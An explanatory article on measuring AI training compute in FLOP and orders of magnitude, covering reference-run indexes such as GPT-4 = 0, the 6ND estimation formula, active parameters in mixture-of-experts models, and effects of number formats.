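# Log-scale measures of frontier AI training compute: reference runs, estimates and the meaning of an order of magnitude

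## Floating-point operations, training runs and orders of magnitude

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It allows researchers to compare models as different as an image classifier from 2012 and a large language model from the 2020s. The largest known training run took about a billion times as many operations as a famous one from 2012, so researchers compare runs by powers of ten, called orders of magnitude. They often describe a model's training compute as some number of orders of magnitude above or below that of a well-known model, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

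OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an early analysis of training compute, named compute, better algorithms and more data as drivers of model improvement. It focused on compute because that was much the easiest of the three to measure. It considered the compute used to train a single model more likely to track how powerful the best models are than the speed of a chip or the size of a data center.

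### What happens in a training run

A language model is essentially a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion of them (Brown et al., 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the model outputs gibberish. To train the model, the developer splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs the model over them. GPT-3's training run covered 300 billion tokens.

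The run repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of text through the model to predict the next token at each position. It compares these predictions with the actual next tokens to calculate the average error, called the loss. In the backward pass, it works back through the model from the loss, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch.

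The forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, explains that the computer must calculate how the error depends on each layer's parameters and how it depends on that layer's inputs, and that each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The total is about six operations per parameter per token.

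Training compute depends on both parameters and tokens, so either number alone can mislead. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, but DeepMind trained it on about four times as many tokens, so their compute totals are within about 3 percent of each other. Some recent small models have an even higher ratio of tokens to parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, under a twentieth of GPT-3's, but by the figures in *ÜberWeb* (2026), it was trained on 36 trillion tokens and used more than five times GPT-3's compute. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so the compute estimate includes only the parameters active for each token. For Trinity Large, that is 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters.

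In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, treats pretraining as the source of the intelligence that the other methods mostly harness. Those methods make up post-training, and the main one is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the developer's software rewards the better ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, lists what models learn at that stage, including how to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

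Post-training uses operations too, and in reinforcement learning they go toward generating answers as well as learning from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts the operations in each stage separately. The distinction mattered little when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, because pretraining then accounted for 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, as Epoch AI estimates, but developers have since come to rely much more on the later stages. A total for a recent model is now ambiguous unless someone states which stages it covers.

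### Amounts and speeds

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. "Floating-point" refers to the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part, and one FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of such numbers, in the definition of Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*. A multiplication followed by an addition makes two. (Some software counts the pair as one, because chips can do both in a single instruction, and so arrives at half the usual figure.)

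FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a chip or cluster. The two are easy to mix up because writers use "FLOPs" for the plural and "FLOPS" for the speed. OpenAI's calculation for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, uses "PF" for a speed on one line and for an amount on the next. The size of the number usually shows which is meant. No existing computer performs 10²⁵ operations in a second, so a figure that large must be an amount.

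Speed multiplied by time gives an amount, and an older unit of training compute comes straight from that. Nvidia's V100, a chip in wide use around 2020, has a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format. Eight of them at top speed make one quadrillion FLOP/s, which is one petaFLOP/s. If they keep it up for a day, which has 86,400 seconds, they perform

10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

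A petaFLOP/s-day, also written "pfs-day" or "PF-day", is the computation done in one day at 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It measures total computation rather than speed, just as a kilowatt-hour measures energy rather than power. OpenAI used the unit in its early charts, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) still reports all its pretraining runs that way. Epoch AI rounds the unit to 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 16 percent too high but makes mental arithmetic easier.

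GPT-3's training compute was 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,630 petaFLOP/s-days. Eight V100s running at peak speed would need ten years to do that much computation. Large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50 percent of their chips' theoretical peak speed, according to Epoch AI, largely because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

### Powers of ten and their logarithms

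Numbers of this size are hard to read when written out, so people use scientific notation, which expresses them as a number between 1 and 10 multiplied by a power of ten. Typed on one line, 3.14 × 10²³ becomes 3.14e23, where "e23" means "times ten to the 23rd power". The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to produce it, so the logarithm of 1e23 is 23 and that of 1e24 is 24. The logarithm of GPT-3's 3.14e23 is about 23.50.

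Four training runs show the range.

| Training run | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7e17 | 17.67 |
| The original Transformer | 2017 | 7.7e18 | 18.89 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.14e23 | 23.50 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5e26 | 26.70 |

The first two figures come from OpenAI, which put the training compute of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, at 0.089 petaFLOP/s-days. Epoch AI's separate count is 7.0e18 FLOP, about a tenth lower. The GPT-3 figure comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. xAI's Grok 4 is the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list.

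On a linear chart one meter tall, with Grok 4's training compute at the top, GPT-3 would be about 0.6 millimeters above zero and AlexNet about a nanometer. A logarithmic chart can show all of them clearly. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* uses one to plot the record for training compute since 2010. Each unit on the vertical axis is a tenfold increase, and growth by the same factor every year appears as a straight line.

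Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. If one run used A times the compute of another, and a third used B times the compute of that one, the third used A × B times as much as the first, and on the logarithmic scale the two distances simply add up:

log₁₀(A × B) = log₁₀ A + log₁₀ B.

Likewise, dividing one compute figure by another means subtracting their logarithms. GPT-3 used 23.50 − 17.67 = 5.83 orders of magnitude more training compute than AlexNet, a factor of nearly 700,000. Grok 4 used 3.20 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, a factor of about 1,600.

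A factor of 2 is 0.30 orders of magnitude, and a factor of 3 is about 0.48. These two values are worth memorizing because most others follow from them. A factor of 6 is 2 × 3, so it comes to 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78. A factor of 5 is 10 divided by 2, which gives 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took 2.5e24 FLOP to train, roughly 8 times GPT-3's total. Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, PaLM should be 0.90 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, which matches their base-10 logarithms of 24.40 and 23.50.

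A gap of 0.3 means about twice the arithmetic and, on the same chips at the same efficiency, about twice the chip time, though it looks small on a chart that spans nine units. Equal steps on the scale also represent very different numbers of operations. Going from 23 to 24 adds 9e23 operations, and going from 25 to 26 adds a hundred times as many.

Amounts of compute have to be added in FLOP before taking the logarithm. If a developer uses 1e26 FLOP for pretraining and 1e25 for post-training, the total is 1.1e26 FLOP, and its logarithm is 26.04. Post-training adds only 0.04 orders of magnitude to the total, even though many complete training runs are no larger than this one stage.

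Finding the midpoint of a range causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose an analyst knows only that a run took between 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP and wants a single best guess. The ordinary average is 5.5e25, but the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the two ends multiplied together, is about 3.2e25. The geometric midpoint is about 3.2 times the lower end, and the upper end is about 3.2 times the midpoint. The ordinary average is 5.5 times the lower end, while the upper end is less than twice the average. On a logarithmic scale, the geometric midpoint is at 25.5, halfway between the ends, and the ordinary average is at 25.74, about three quarters of the way up.

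The geometric midpoint is generally the better guess for training compute because errors in an estimate tend to be multiplicative. A run may have used twice as many chips as the analyst assumed, for example, or lasted half as long. The ordinary average is the right one for budgeting the total electricity of a hundred such runs. Rounding to a power of ten also uses the geometric midpoint, so the dividing line between "about 1e26" and "about 1e27" is 3.2e26, rather than 5e26 or 5.5e26, and Grok 4, at 5e26, rounds up.

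### Why outsiders have to estimate

These calculations need a starting figure, and developers have not published one for most of the leading models. Developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. A rival who knows a model's training compute and can test its performance learns a fair amount about how efficient the developer's methods are.

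The gap also affects the reference points. GPT-4 was the first model above 1e25 FLOP in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, but its estimate relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI at one point counted 33 models at or above 1e25 FLOP. It had to judge which image and video models might belong among them from how much users liked the output and how much computing power the developers had. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* now uses color to show whether each figure came from the developer or from an estimate.

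On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, and that outsiders had generally guessed too high. IT之家 reports that he acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in saying so. McCandlish gave no figure for any particular model, but his statement cast doubt on existing estimates. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread posted the next day, the analyst Vladimir Nesov revisited an earlier guess of 3e26 FLOP for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models and considered what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that, or 0.60 orders of magnitude lower.

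To interpret the claim that a new model is, say, 1.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-4 in training compute, a reader needs to know which run is set as zero on the scale and what that run's total includes. The reader also needs to know how good the inputs are, since many of them are estimates. Even with perfect inputs, the claim is hard to interpret without knowing how much time and money ten times more compute takes, and how much more capable the resulting model is.

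## Building a logarithmic scale from a reference run

A compute index expresses a model's training compute as a distance, in orders of magnitude, from a reference run. The formula is

I = log₁₀(C / C_ref),

where C is the model's training compute and C_ref is the reference run's, both in FLOP. A model that took as much compute as the reference run scores 0. Ten times as much gives a score of 1, and a tenth as much gives −1. To turn a score back into an amount, raise ten to that power and multiply by C_ref. A score of 1.5 therefore means about 32 times the reference run.

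A logarithmic scale needs a zero point, a base and a unit. The zero point here is the reference run. The base is 10, which is convenient because people already write amounts of training compute as powers of ten. In base 2, the score would count doublings, and every model's score would be 3.32 times as large. The unit is one order of magnitude, but a point could stand for a different factor, as in acoustics, where ten decibels make a factor of ten in sound intensity. Changing either the base or the unit multiplies every score by a constant, so a reader only needs to know what factor one point stands for.

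FLOP and petaFLOP/s-days give the same score because the formula divides one amount by another. Both amounts must count the same kind of operation, though. According to *Estimation*, a page of Epoch AI's database documentation, the figures for some older models count integer operations rather than floating-point ones. For recent models, number formats matter more. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 Epoch AI analysis, gives the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip as about 1e15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 2e15 on 8-bit numbers, so the same chips running for the same time can produce a score 0.30 higher in the 8-bit format.

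A gap on the index may not match the gap in chip time when two runs use different number formats. In the thread that backslashN started, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, due in January 2027, would take about 1.5e27 operations in a 16-bit format. Nesov had earlier expected a 2027 frontier model to take 6e27 operations in an 8-bit format, which is 0.60 higher on the index. But Nesov also puts Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times as fast in the 8-bit format, and at that ratio the two runs would need nearly the same chip time.

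### GPT-4 as zero

The table below uses Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 as the zero point. Its last column repeats the calculation with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the reference run.

| Run or amount | Training compute (FLOP) | Index, GPT-4 = 0 | Index, Llama 3.1 405B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2e21 | −4.02 | −4.28 |
| GPT-3 | 3.14e23 | −1.83 | −2.08 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 0 | −0.26 |
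| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | +0.26 | 0 |
| A round 1e26 | 1e26 | +0.68 | +0.42 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | +1.34 | +1.08 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | +1.38 | +1.12 |

Apart from rounding, the two columns differ by 0.26 in every row. To see why, take any model X and two possible reference runs, A and B. Then

log₁₀(C_X / C_B) = log₁₀(C_X / C_A) + log₁₀(C_A / C_B).

The last term does not contain X, so switching the reference run from A to B adds the same constant to every score. Subtracting model Y's score from model X's cancels the constant and leaves log₁₀(C_X / C_Y), which does not depend on the reference run. Grok 3 is therefore 0.66 above the 1e26 line, a factor of 4.6, in both columns and would be with any other reference run.

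Changing the reference run does change statements about distance from zero. "Ten times GPT-4" means 2.1e26 FLOP, while "ten times Llama 3.1 405B" means 3.8e26. A model trained with 3e26 FLOP scores +1.15 relative to GPT-4 and +0.90 relative to Llama, so it is at least an order of magnitude above the reference run only when that run is GPT-4. Ratios of scores change too. Grok 3's score is about twice that of the 1e26 line when GPT-4 is zero, and about 2.6 times when Llama is. Neither ratio has any meaning, just as 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

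### Why a logarithm

The most common argument for a logarithmic scale is the range of the figures. That argument is decisive for a chart that starts with AlexNet, but weaker for one that covers only the recent leaders. Epoch AI gave figures for 25 of the 33 models on its mid-2025 list, and 23 of those figures were between 1.0e25 and 6.4e25. On a linear chart one meter tall, with Grok 3 at the top, those 23 models would be cramped but readable, between 2 and 14 centimeters from the bottom.

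A logarithm also suits exponential growth, because it turns the curve into a straight line. The index rises by 0.60 a year if growth is fourfold and by 0.70 if it is fivefold. To test whether growth was exponential, Epoch AI used data from 2010 to May 2024 to compare a simple exponential with three alternatives: an exponential whose growth rate changes at some date, one with a sudden jump, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Among notable models (a broad group that includes highly cited and widely used ones), none of the alternatives was consistently better than the simple exponential, which had compute growing 4.1 times a year.

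Training compute grew less steadily for the leading models. For models in the top ten by training compute at their release, a trend with a change in growth rate fit the data better than one with a constant rate in all 1,000 random resamplings. Growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2 times a year, which appears on a logarithmic chart as a bend to a shallower slope. That figure excludes two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3 times a year.

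The exponential has still been useful for prediction. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, Epoch AI calculated that growth of four to five times a year would bring the largest run to between 1e25 and 3e25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023. Its rounded estimate for GPT-4 is 2e25. For Google's Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, the same rates gave 4e25 to 8e25, and the estimate is 5e25. The ends of both ranges are within about 0.3 orders of magnitude of the estimates. The growth rates came partly from data about those same years, so this was not a blind test. Data from before GPT-3 supported rates from three to seven times a year, which would have given a range for GPT-4 about one order of magnitude wide.

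The trend is harder to see in the latest records. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth among frontier language models at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year since 2020. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 1e26 FLOP. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, only 0.04 orders of magnitude above Grok 3. At 0.7 a year, the record should have risen by about one order of magnitude in that time. Secrecy probably explains part of the shortfall, because a run of unknown size can't set a public record. But if most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP, as McCandlish stated, part of the shortfall is probably real.

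Estimation errors are a better reason to use a logarithm, at least for comparing current models. These errors tend to be multiplicative, so Epoch AI states them as factors. It treats its "Confident" records as accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30, in either direction. On the index these become ±0.48, ±1 and ±1.48, whatever the size of the run. On a linear chart, the error bar for a Speculative estimate of 1e26 FLOP would extend thirty times as far above the estimate as below it.

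Some errors don't fit this pattern. Omitting a stage of training, for example, is an additive error, which matters more for a small run than for a large one. Multiplicative errors also may not average out. If outsiders have generally overestimated the training compute of Claude models, their estimates will have symmetrical error bars on a logarithmic scale, but those bars will be centered on values that are too high.

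Then there is the link to performance. In controlled experiments, a language model's loss falls roughly as a power law in training compute, L = aC^(−b), where a and b are constants. Taking logarithms gives

log₁₀ L = log₁₀ a − b log₁₀ C,

which is a straight line. Each extra point on the index multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b). If equal steps in compute bring equal proportional improvements, a scale with equal steps is the natural one.

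The power-law argument is the easiest to take too far. Many fitted curves include a floor below which loss cannot fall, and in those curves only the part above the floor shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. Loss also measures only the pretrained model. As Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so the power law gives no reason to expect equal gains from each tenfold increase in compute for that stage. A power law also describes one training method at different sizes, but developers keep changing their methods. IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders had expected.

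A logarithmic scale obscures absolute amounts. GPT-4 is 1.83 above GPT-3, and Grok 3 is only 1.34 above GPT-4, so the more recent step looks smaller. But going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 added 2.1e25 FLOP, while going from GPT-4 to Grok 3 added 4.4e26, about 21 times as much. Comparing steps by their electricity or chip use therefore requires converting the scores back to FLOP first.

### Fixed and moving zero points

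A famous run makes the scale easy to grasp, because readers have some idea of what GPT-4 could do. Its drawback is that the zero point is only as good as the estimate for that run. A round power of ten avoids this. With 1e25 FLOP as zero, the index is just the logarithm minus 25. GPT-4 then scores +0.32 and Grok 3 scores +1.66, and no new evidence about any model can move the zero. (A plain chart of log₁₀ FLOP is the extreme case, with a reference "run" of a single operation.)

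Writers often blur the distinction between a reference run's compute and a round threshold near it. A headline in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reads "Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4", but the threshold was 1e25 FLOP, less than half of GPT-4's estimated 2.1e25. Of the 25 models with a compute figure on the mid-2025 list, nine are below GPT-4. The phrase is reasonable if "scale" means the nearest power of ten, but it would mislead someone who took GPT-4's compute as the minimum.

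GPT version numbers provide a more informal scale, on which each whole number stands for roughly 100 times more compute. This fits the early models on average. GPT-3 took about 157 times GPT-2's compute and GPT-4 took about 67 times GPT-3's, which together make 4.02 orders of magnitude, or almost exactly two per step. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in the Situational Awareness series, Leopold Aschenbrenner followed progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and advised readers who kept being surprised by AI to "just start counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). He also counts gains from better algorithms, so an order of magnitude in the essay does not always mean ten times more operations.

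The 100-fold rule works badly after GPT-4. GPT-4.5 should have been half a step up, at ten times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates that it used 6.4e25 FLOP, only about three times as much as GPT-4, though it inferred this figure from benchmark scores and labels it low-precision. According to the publication Transformer, the model's release in February 2025 was widely seen as disappointing, and AI companies were already doubting the returns from larger pretraining runs. Under the rule, GPT-5 would have needed about 2.1e27 FLOP and GPT-6 about 2.1e29, while the largest known run from any developer is 5e26. Companies choose version numbers for commercial reasons and don't have to increase compute 100-fold for each new one.

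The zero point can also move, as it does if the reference run is always the largest one so far. That run scores 0 and smaller runs score below 0. GPT-4 would have started at 0 in March 2023, then dropped to −0.38 when Gemini Ultra appeared and to −1.34 with Grok 3, even though its training compute hadn't changed. On any given date the gaps between models are the same as on a fixed scale, but scores from different dates aren't comparable.

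That drift can be useful for regulation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) compares fixed legal thresholds with "frontier-connected" ones, which rise with the largest training run. A frontier-connected rule might cover every model within one order of magnitude of the record, or above −1 on the moving scale. As compute grows, more and more models cross a fixed threshold each year, while the number near the frontier stays fairly stable. A fixed threshold suits a regulator who thinks a certain amount of compute is dangerous in itself, but one who wants to watch the leaders is better served by a moving threshold. A moving threshold is harder to apply in practice because somebody has to know how large the largest run was.

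Epoch AI uses both a moving and a fixed standard in its definitions. Its "frontier" models are those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released, and its "large-scale" models are those trained with more than 1e23 FLOP. Because the second threshold is fixed, GPT-3 will always count as large-scale, even though its training compute is now more than three orders of magnitude below the record.

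### A worked case: 2e29 FLOP by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI projected that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It extrapolated from Llama 3.1 405B at the 4.1-fold annual growth it had measured. Multiplying compute by 4.1 adds 0.61 to the index, so six years of growth raises Llama's +0.26 to about +3.9, or 1.8e29 FLOP, which rounds to 2e29.

The trend alone cannot show that such a run is possible, so Epoch AI also estimated the largest run each of four constraints would allow. The ranges in the table are its 80 percent confidence intervals. The power estimate is for a run spread over several data centers.

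| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Index, GPT-4 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2e28 to 2e30 | +3.0 to +5.0 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 | +3.7 to +5.4 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 | +3.5 to +7.0 |
| Unavoidable delays in computation | 3e30 to 1e32 | +5.2 to +6.7 |

The projected run is at the geometric midpoint of the range for power, which Epoch AI expected to be the first limit developers would reach. Power could therefore stop them an order of magnitude short of the projection or allow an order of magnitude more. Epoch AI was projecting what would be feasible, and mostly left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

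To convey the size of 2e29 FLOP, Epoch AI noted that such a run would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. This is correct, since GPT-2 scores −4.02 and the projected run +3.98, each a factor of about 10,000 from GPT-4. Epoch AI also suggested that the advance might be as drastic as the one from GPT-2's rudimentary text to GPT-4's problem-solving. That depends on equal steps in compute producing similar gains in ability, and the scale cannot show whether they do. The step up from GPT-4 would also take nearly 10,000 times as many additional operations as the step from GPT-2 did, and Epoch AI estimated that the run would need about 6 gigawatts of power, compared with 27 megawatts for Llama 3.1 405B.

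Going from Grok 4's +1.38 to +3.98 by the end of 2030 would require growth of about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. That is slightly slower than the growth rate Epoch AI reports since 2020, but much faster than the public record has risen since early 2025.

### What makes a good reference run

A reference run should be well known and documented well enough that its compute is not a guess, and its name should refer to one model with one compute total. GPT-4 is well known but poorly documented, and Epoch AI labels its own estimate low-precision. The name is also ambiguous, because OpenAI used it for a family of models. Someone who compares a new model with "GPT-4" may mean GPT-4 Turbo, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.2e25 FLOP, or GPT-4o, at 3.8e25. Setting the scale's zero at GPT-4 Turbo instead of the original GPT-4 would hardly change the scores, but setting it at GPT-4o would lower every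 score by 0.26.

Llama 3.1 405B is much better documented than GPT-4. Meta published its parameter count and dataset size, from which Epoch AI calculated 3.8e25 FLOP of training compute, an estimate it labels high-precision. The hardware details allow a rough check. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days in a 16-bit format. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, those chips could have performed at most about 1e26 operations, so the run averaged 38 percent of their peak speed, well within the normal range for large training runs. The same check would not work for GPT-4, because its hardware and training duration are known only from second-hand reports.

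Few people outside the field have a sense of what Llama 3.1 405B could do, so "ten times Llama 3.1 405B" would mean less to a member of parliament than "ten times GPT-4". A sensible compromise is to keep GPT-4 as the named reference but fix zero at 2.1e25 FLOP, regardless of what later evidence shows. If OpenAI then publishes a different total, only GPT-4's score will change. If zero is instead defined as GPT-4's actual training compute, the same news will change every score except GPT-4's. Under either definition, anyone who publishes an index should print C_ref next to it.

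No organization appears to publish a standing index with a named reference run and regular updates, though some publications have similar names. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* tracks chips, computing clusters and the chips that research papers cite, but does not score training runs. The Inference Performance Index, listed among the November 2026 releases in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, rates hardware for running finished models. The closest equivalent is Poleg's monthly chart of the record for training compute. It has no reference run, but subtracting 25.32 from any value on its vertical axis gives the index with GPT-4 as zero.

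## Counting operations when the design is disclosed

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of tokens in its training run, anyone can estimate the training compute with one formula:

C = 6ND.

N is the number of parameters that each token uses, and D is the number of tokens the run processes, counting repeated text each time. Epoch AI prefers this method to estimates from chips and training time, because those usually depend on a guess about utilization.

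### Where the six comes from

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters. A layer that turns n input numbers into m output numbers has one parameter for every pair of an input and an output, or mn in all. To get one output, the computer multiplies each input by the parameter for that input and output, then adds up the results. This takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, or roughly 2n operations. All m outputs take about 2mn operations, so the forward pass needs about two operations per parameter for each token.

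The backward pass does that amount of work twice at each layer, once for the parameters and once for the inputs, which adds four operations per parameter for each token. The total is

C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, an online guide, reaches the same result by adding up the operations for every parameter table in a standard Transformer layer.

Adjusting the parameters also takes operations, but only once per batch. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, each batch for Llama 3.1 405B had about 16 million tokens. Each parameter therefore accounted for nearly 100 million operations per batch, while adjusting it takes a few dozen at most.

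Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 = 3.79e25 FLOP.

Meta's own figure is 3.8e25. The match shows that Meta counts operations in the same way, but it is not an independent check, because Meta probably used this formula too.

### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is usually attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones in its sequence. The comparisons multiply pairs of calculated numbers, with no parameters involved, so N does not reflect them. They take about four operations in the forward pass for each earlier token, per layer and per unit of the model's width. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Meta mostly trained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens, in which a token has 4,096 others before it on average:

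4 × 126 × 16,384 × 4,096 = 3.4e10 operations per token.

The parameters take 2 × 405e9 = 8.1e11 operations per token in the forward pass, so attention adds about 4 percent, or 0.02 on the index. Including the backward pass triples both amounts, so the ratio stays the same. Attention's share grows with sequence length, however. Meta later extended the model to sequences of 131,072 tokens, and at that length the same calculation shows attention adding 67 percent.

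Embeddings cause a smaller error in the other direction. A model starts by looking up each token in a table of parameters, and a lookup involves no arithmetic, so Epoch AI counts it as zero operations. The table at the other end, which turns the model's final result into a prediction, is used in a multiplication. In Llama 3.1 405B, each table has 2.1 billion parameters, about half a percent of the total.

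The tables matter more in small models with large vocabularies. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, including one labeled 3.7B. That model has 5.06 billion parameters, including 1.28 billion in the two tables. With 21.9 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 6.7e23 FLOP if N includes both tables and 5.0e23 if it includes neither. The best count includes only the output table and gives 5.8e23.

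Some runs also repeat part of the forward pass. The backward pass needs intermediate results, called activations, which take a lot of memory to store, so developers can discard them and recalculate them later. Recomputing everything raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight, which would add 0.12 to the index. 6ND excludes this work because the model learns nothing extra from it, although it uses chip time. Meta had enough memory to avoid recomputation on the 8,192-token sequences.

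### Active parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, in which every token uses essentially all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, called the active ones, and N counts only those. Most layers of the largest K2-Horizon model have 192 small networks, called experts. For each token, a router selects 8 of them, and the other 184 do no arithmetic. One additional expert handles every token.

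DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because DeepSeek disclosed both its design and its chip time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active ones and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. The correct count is

6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 = 3.29e24 FLOP.

Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count instead of its active count gives 5.96e25 operations, about 18 times too high. On the index with GPT-4 as zero, this mistake would move the model from −0.81 to +0.45. DeepSeek-V3 would appear to have taken over 50 percent more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, when it actually took less than a tenth as much.

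Ranking models by total parameters can also put them in the wrong order for training compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) has a trillion parameters, about 50 percent more than DeepSeek-V3. But only 32 billion are active, and Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.98e24 FLOP, 9 percent less than DeepSeek-V3.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3 against its chip time

DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.59e9 chip-seconds, on Nvidia's H800. Dividing the operation count by that time gives the average speed of each chip:

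3.29e24 ÷ 9.59e9 = 3.4e14 FLOP/s.

The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It has slower connections between chips but the same peak speeds for this kind of work, about 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 2e15 in 8-bit ones. Utilization was therefore 34 percent of the 16-bit peak, or 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. Both figures would be somewhat higher if the count included attention.

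The first figure is well within the usual range of 30 to 50 percent. An analyst who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed that range at 16-bit speed would have estimated 2.9e24 to 4.8e24 FLOP. The operation count falls inside this estimate, and neither end is more than 0.16 orders of magnitude from it. The check would also have exposed the mistake of using total parameters, because 5.96e25 FLOP in the same time would require each chip to run at three times its 8-bit peak.

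But DeepSeek trained the model largely in FP8, an 8-bit format. An analyst who knew this and applied 30 to 50 percent utilization to the 8-bit peak would have got 5.8e24 to 9.6e24 operations, roughly two to three times too high, so knowing the format would have made the estimate worse. The usual utilization range comes mostly from 16-bit training. The connections between chips do not speed up in step with the arithmetic, and DeepSeek's mixed-precision method kept some operations in wider formats. Meta's chips averaged more operations per second than DeepSeek's, about 4.0e14, in a 16-bit format, though on a dense model and with faster connections.

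### The same operation in different number formats

Epoch AI doesn't adjust for number format, so a multiplication counts as one operation in both BF16, a 16-bit format, and FP8, which is faster but less precise. The 6ND formula doesn't depend on the format either, since the parameter and token counts are the same in both. DeepSeek-V3's count would still be 3.29e24 operations if DeepSeek had trained it entirely in BF16.

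DeepSeek counts operations differently when measuring the compute needed to run its models. A chart in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) counts a BF16 operation as 1, an FP8 operation as 0.5 and an FP4 operation as 0.25. If DeepSeek-V3 had been trained entirely in FP8, those weights would halve its total to 1.6e24 and lower its index by 0.30. A weighted count is useful for comparing chip time, but it depends on what the hardware can do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that existing chips multiply FP4 numbers by FP8 numbers no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers, so using FP4 doesn't always bring the expected speedup.

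Without weights for numeric format, up to 0.30 of a successor's higher score can come from a switch to FP8 rather than from more chips or a longer run. The extra operations are real and can go into more parameters or more tokens, but they don't indicate a larger investment. Developers also don't all switch at once. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) suggests that models from the same year will often differ in format.

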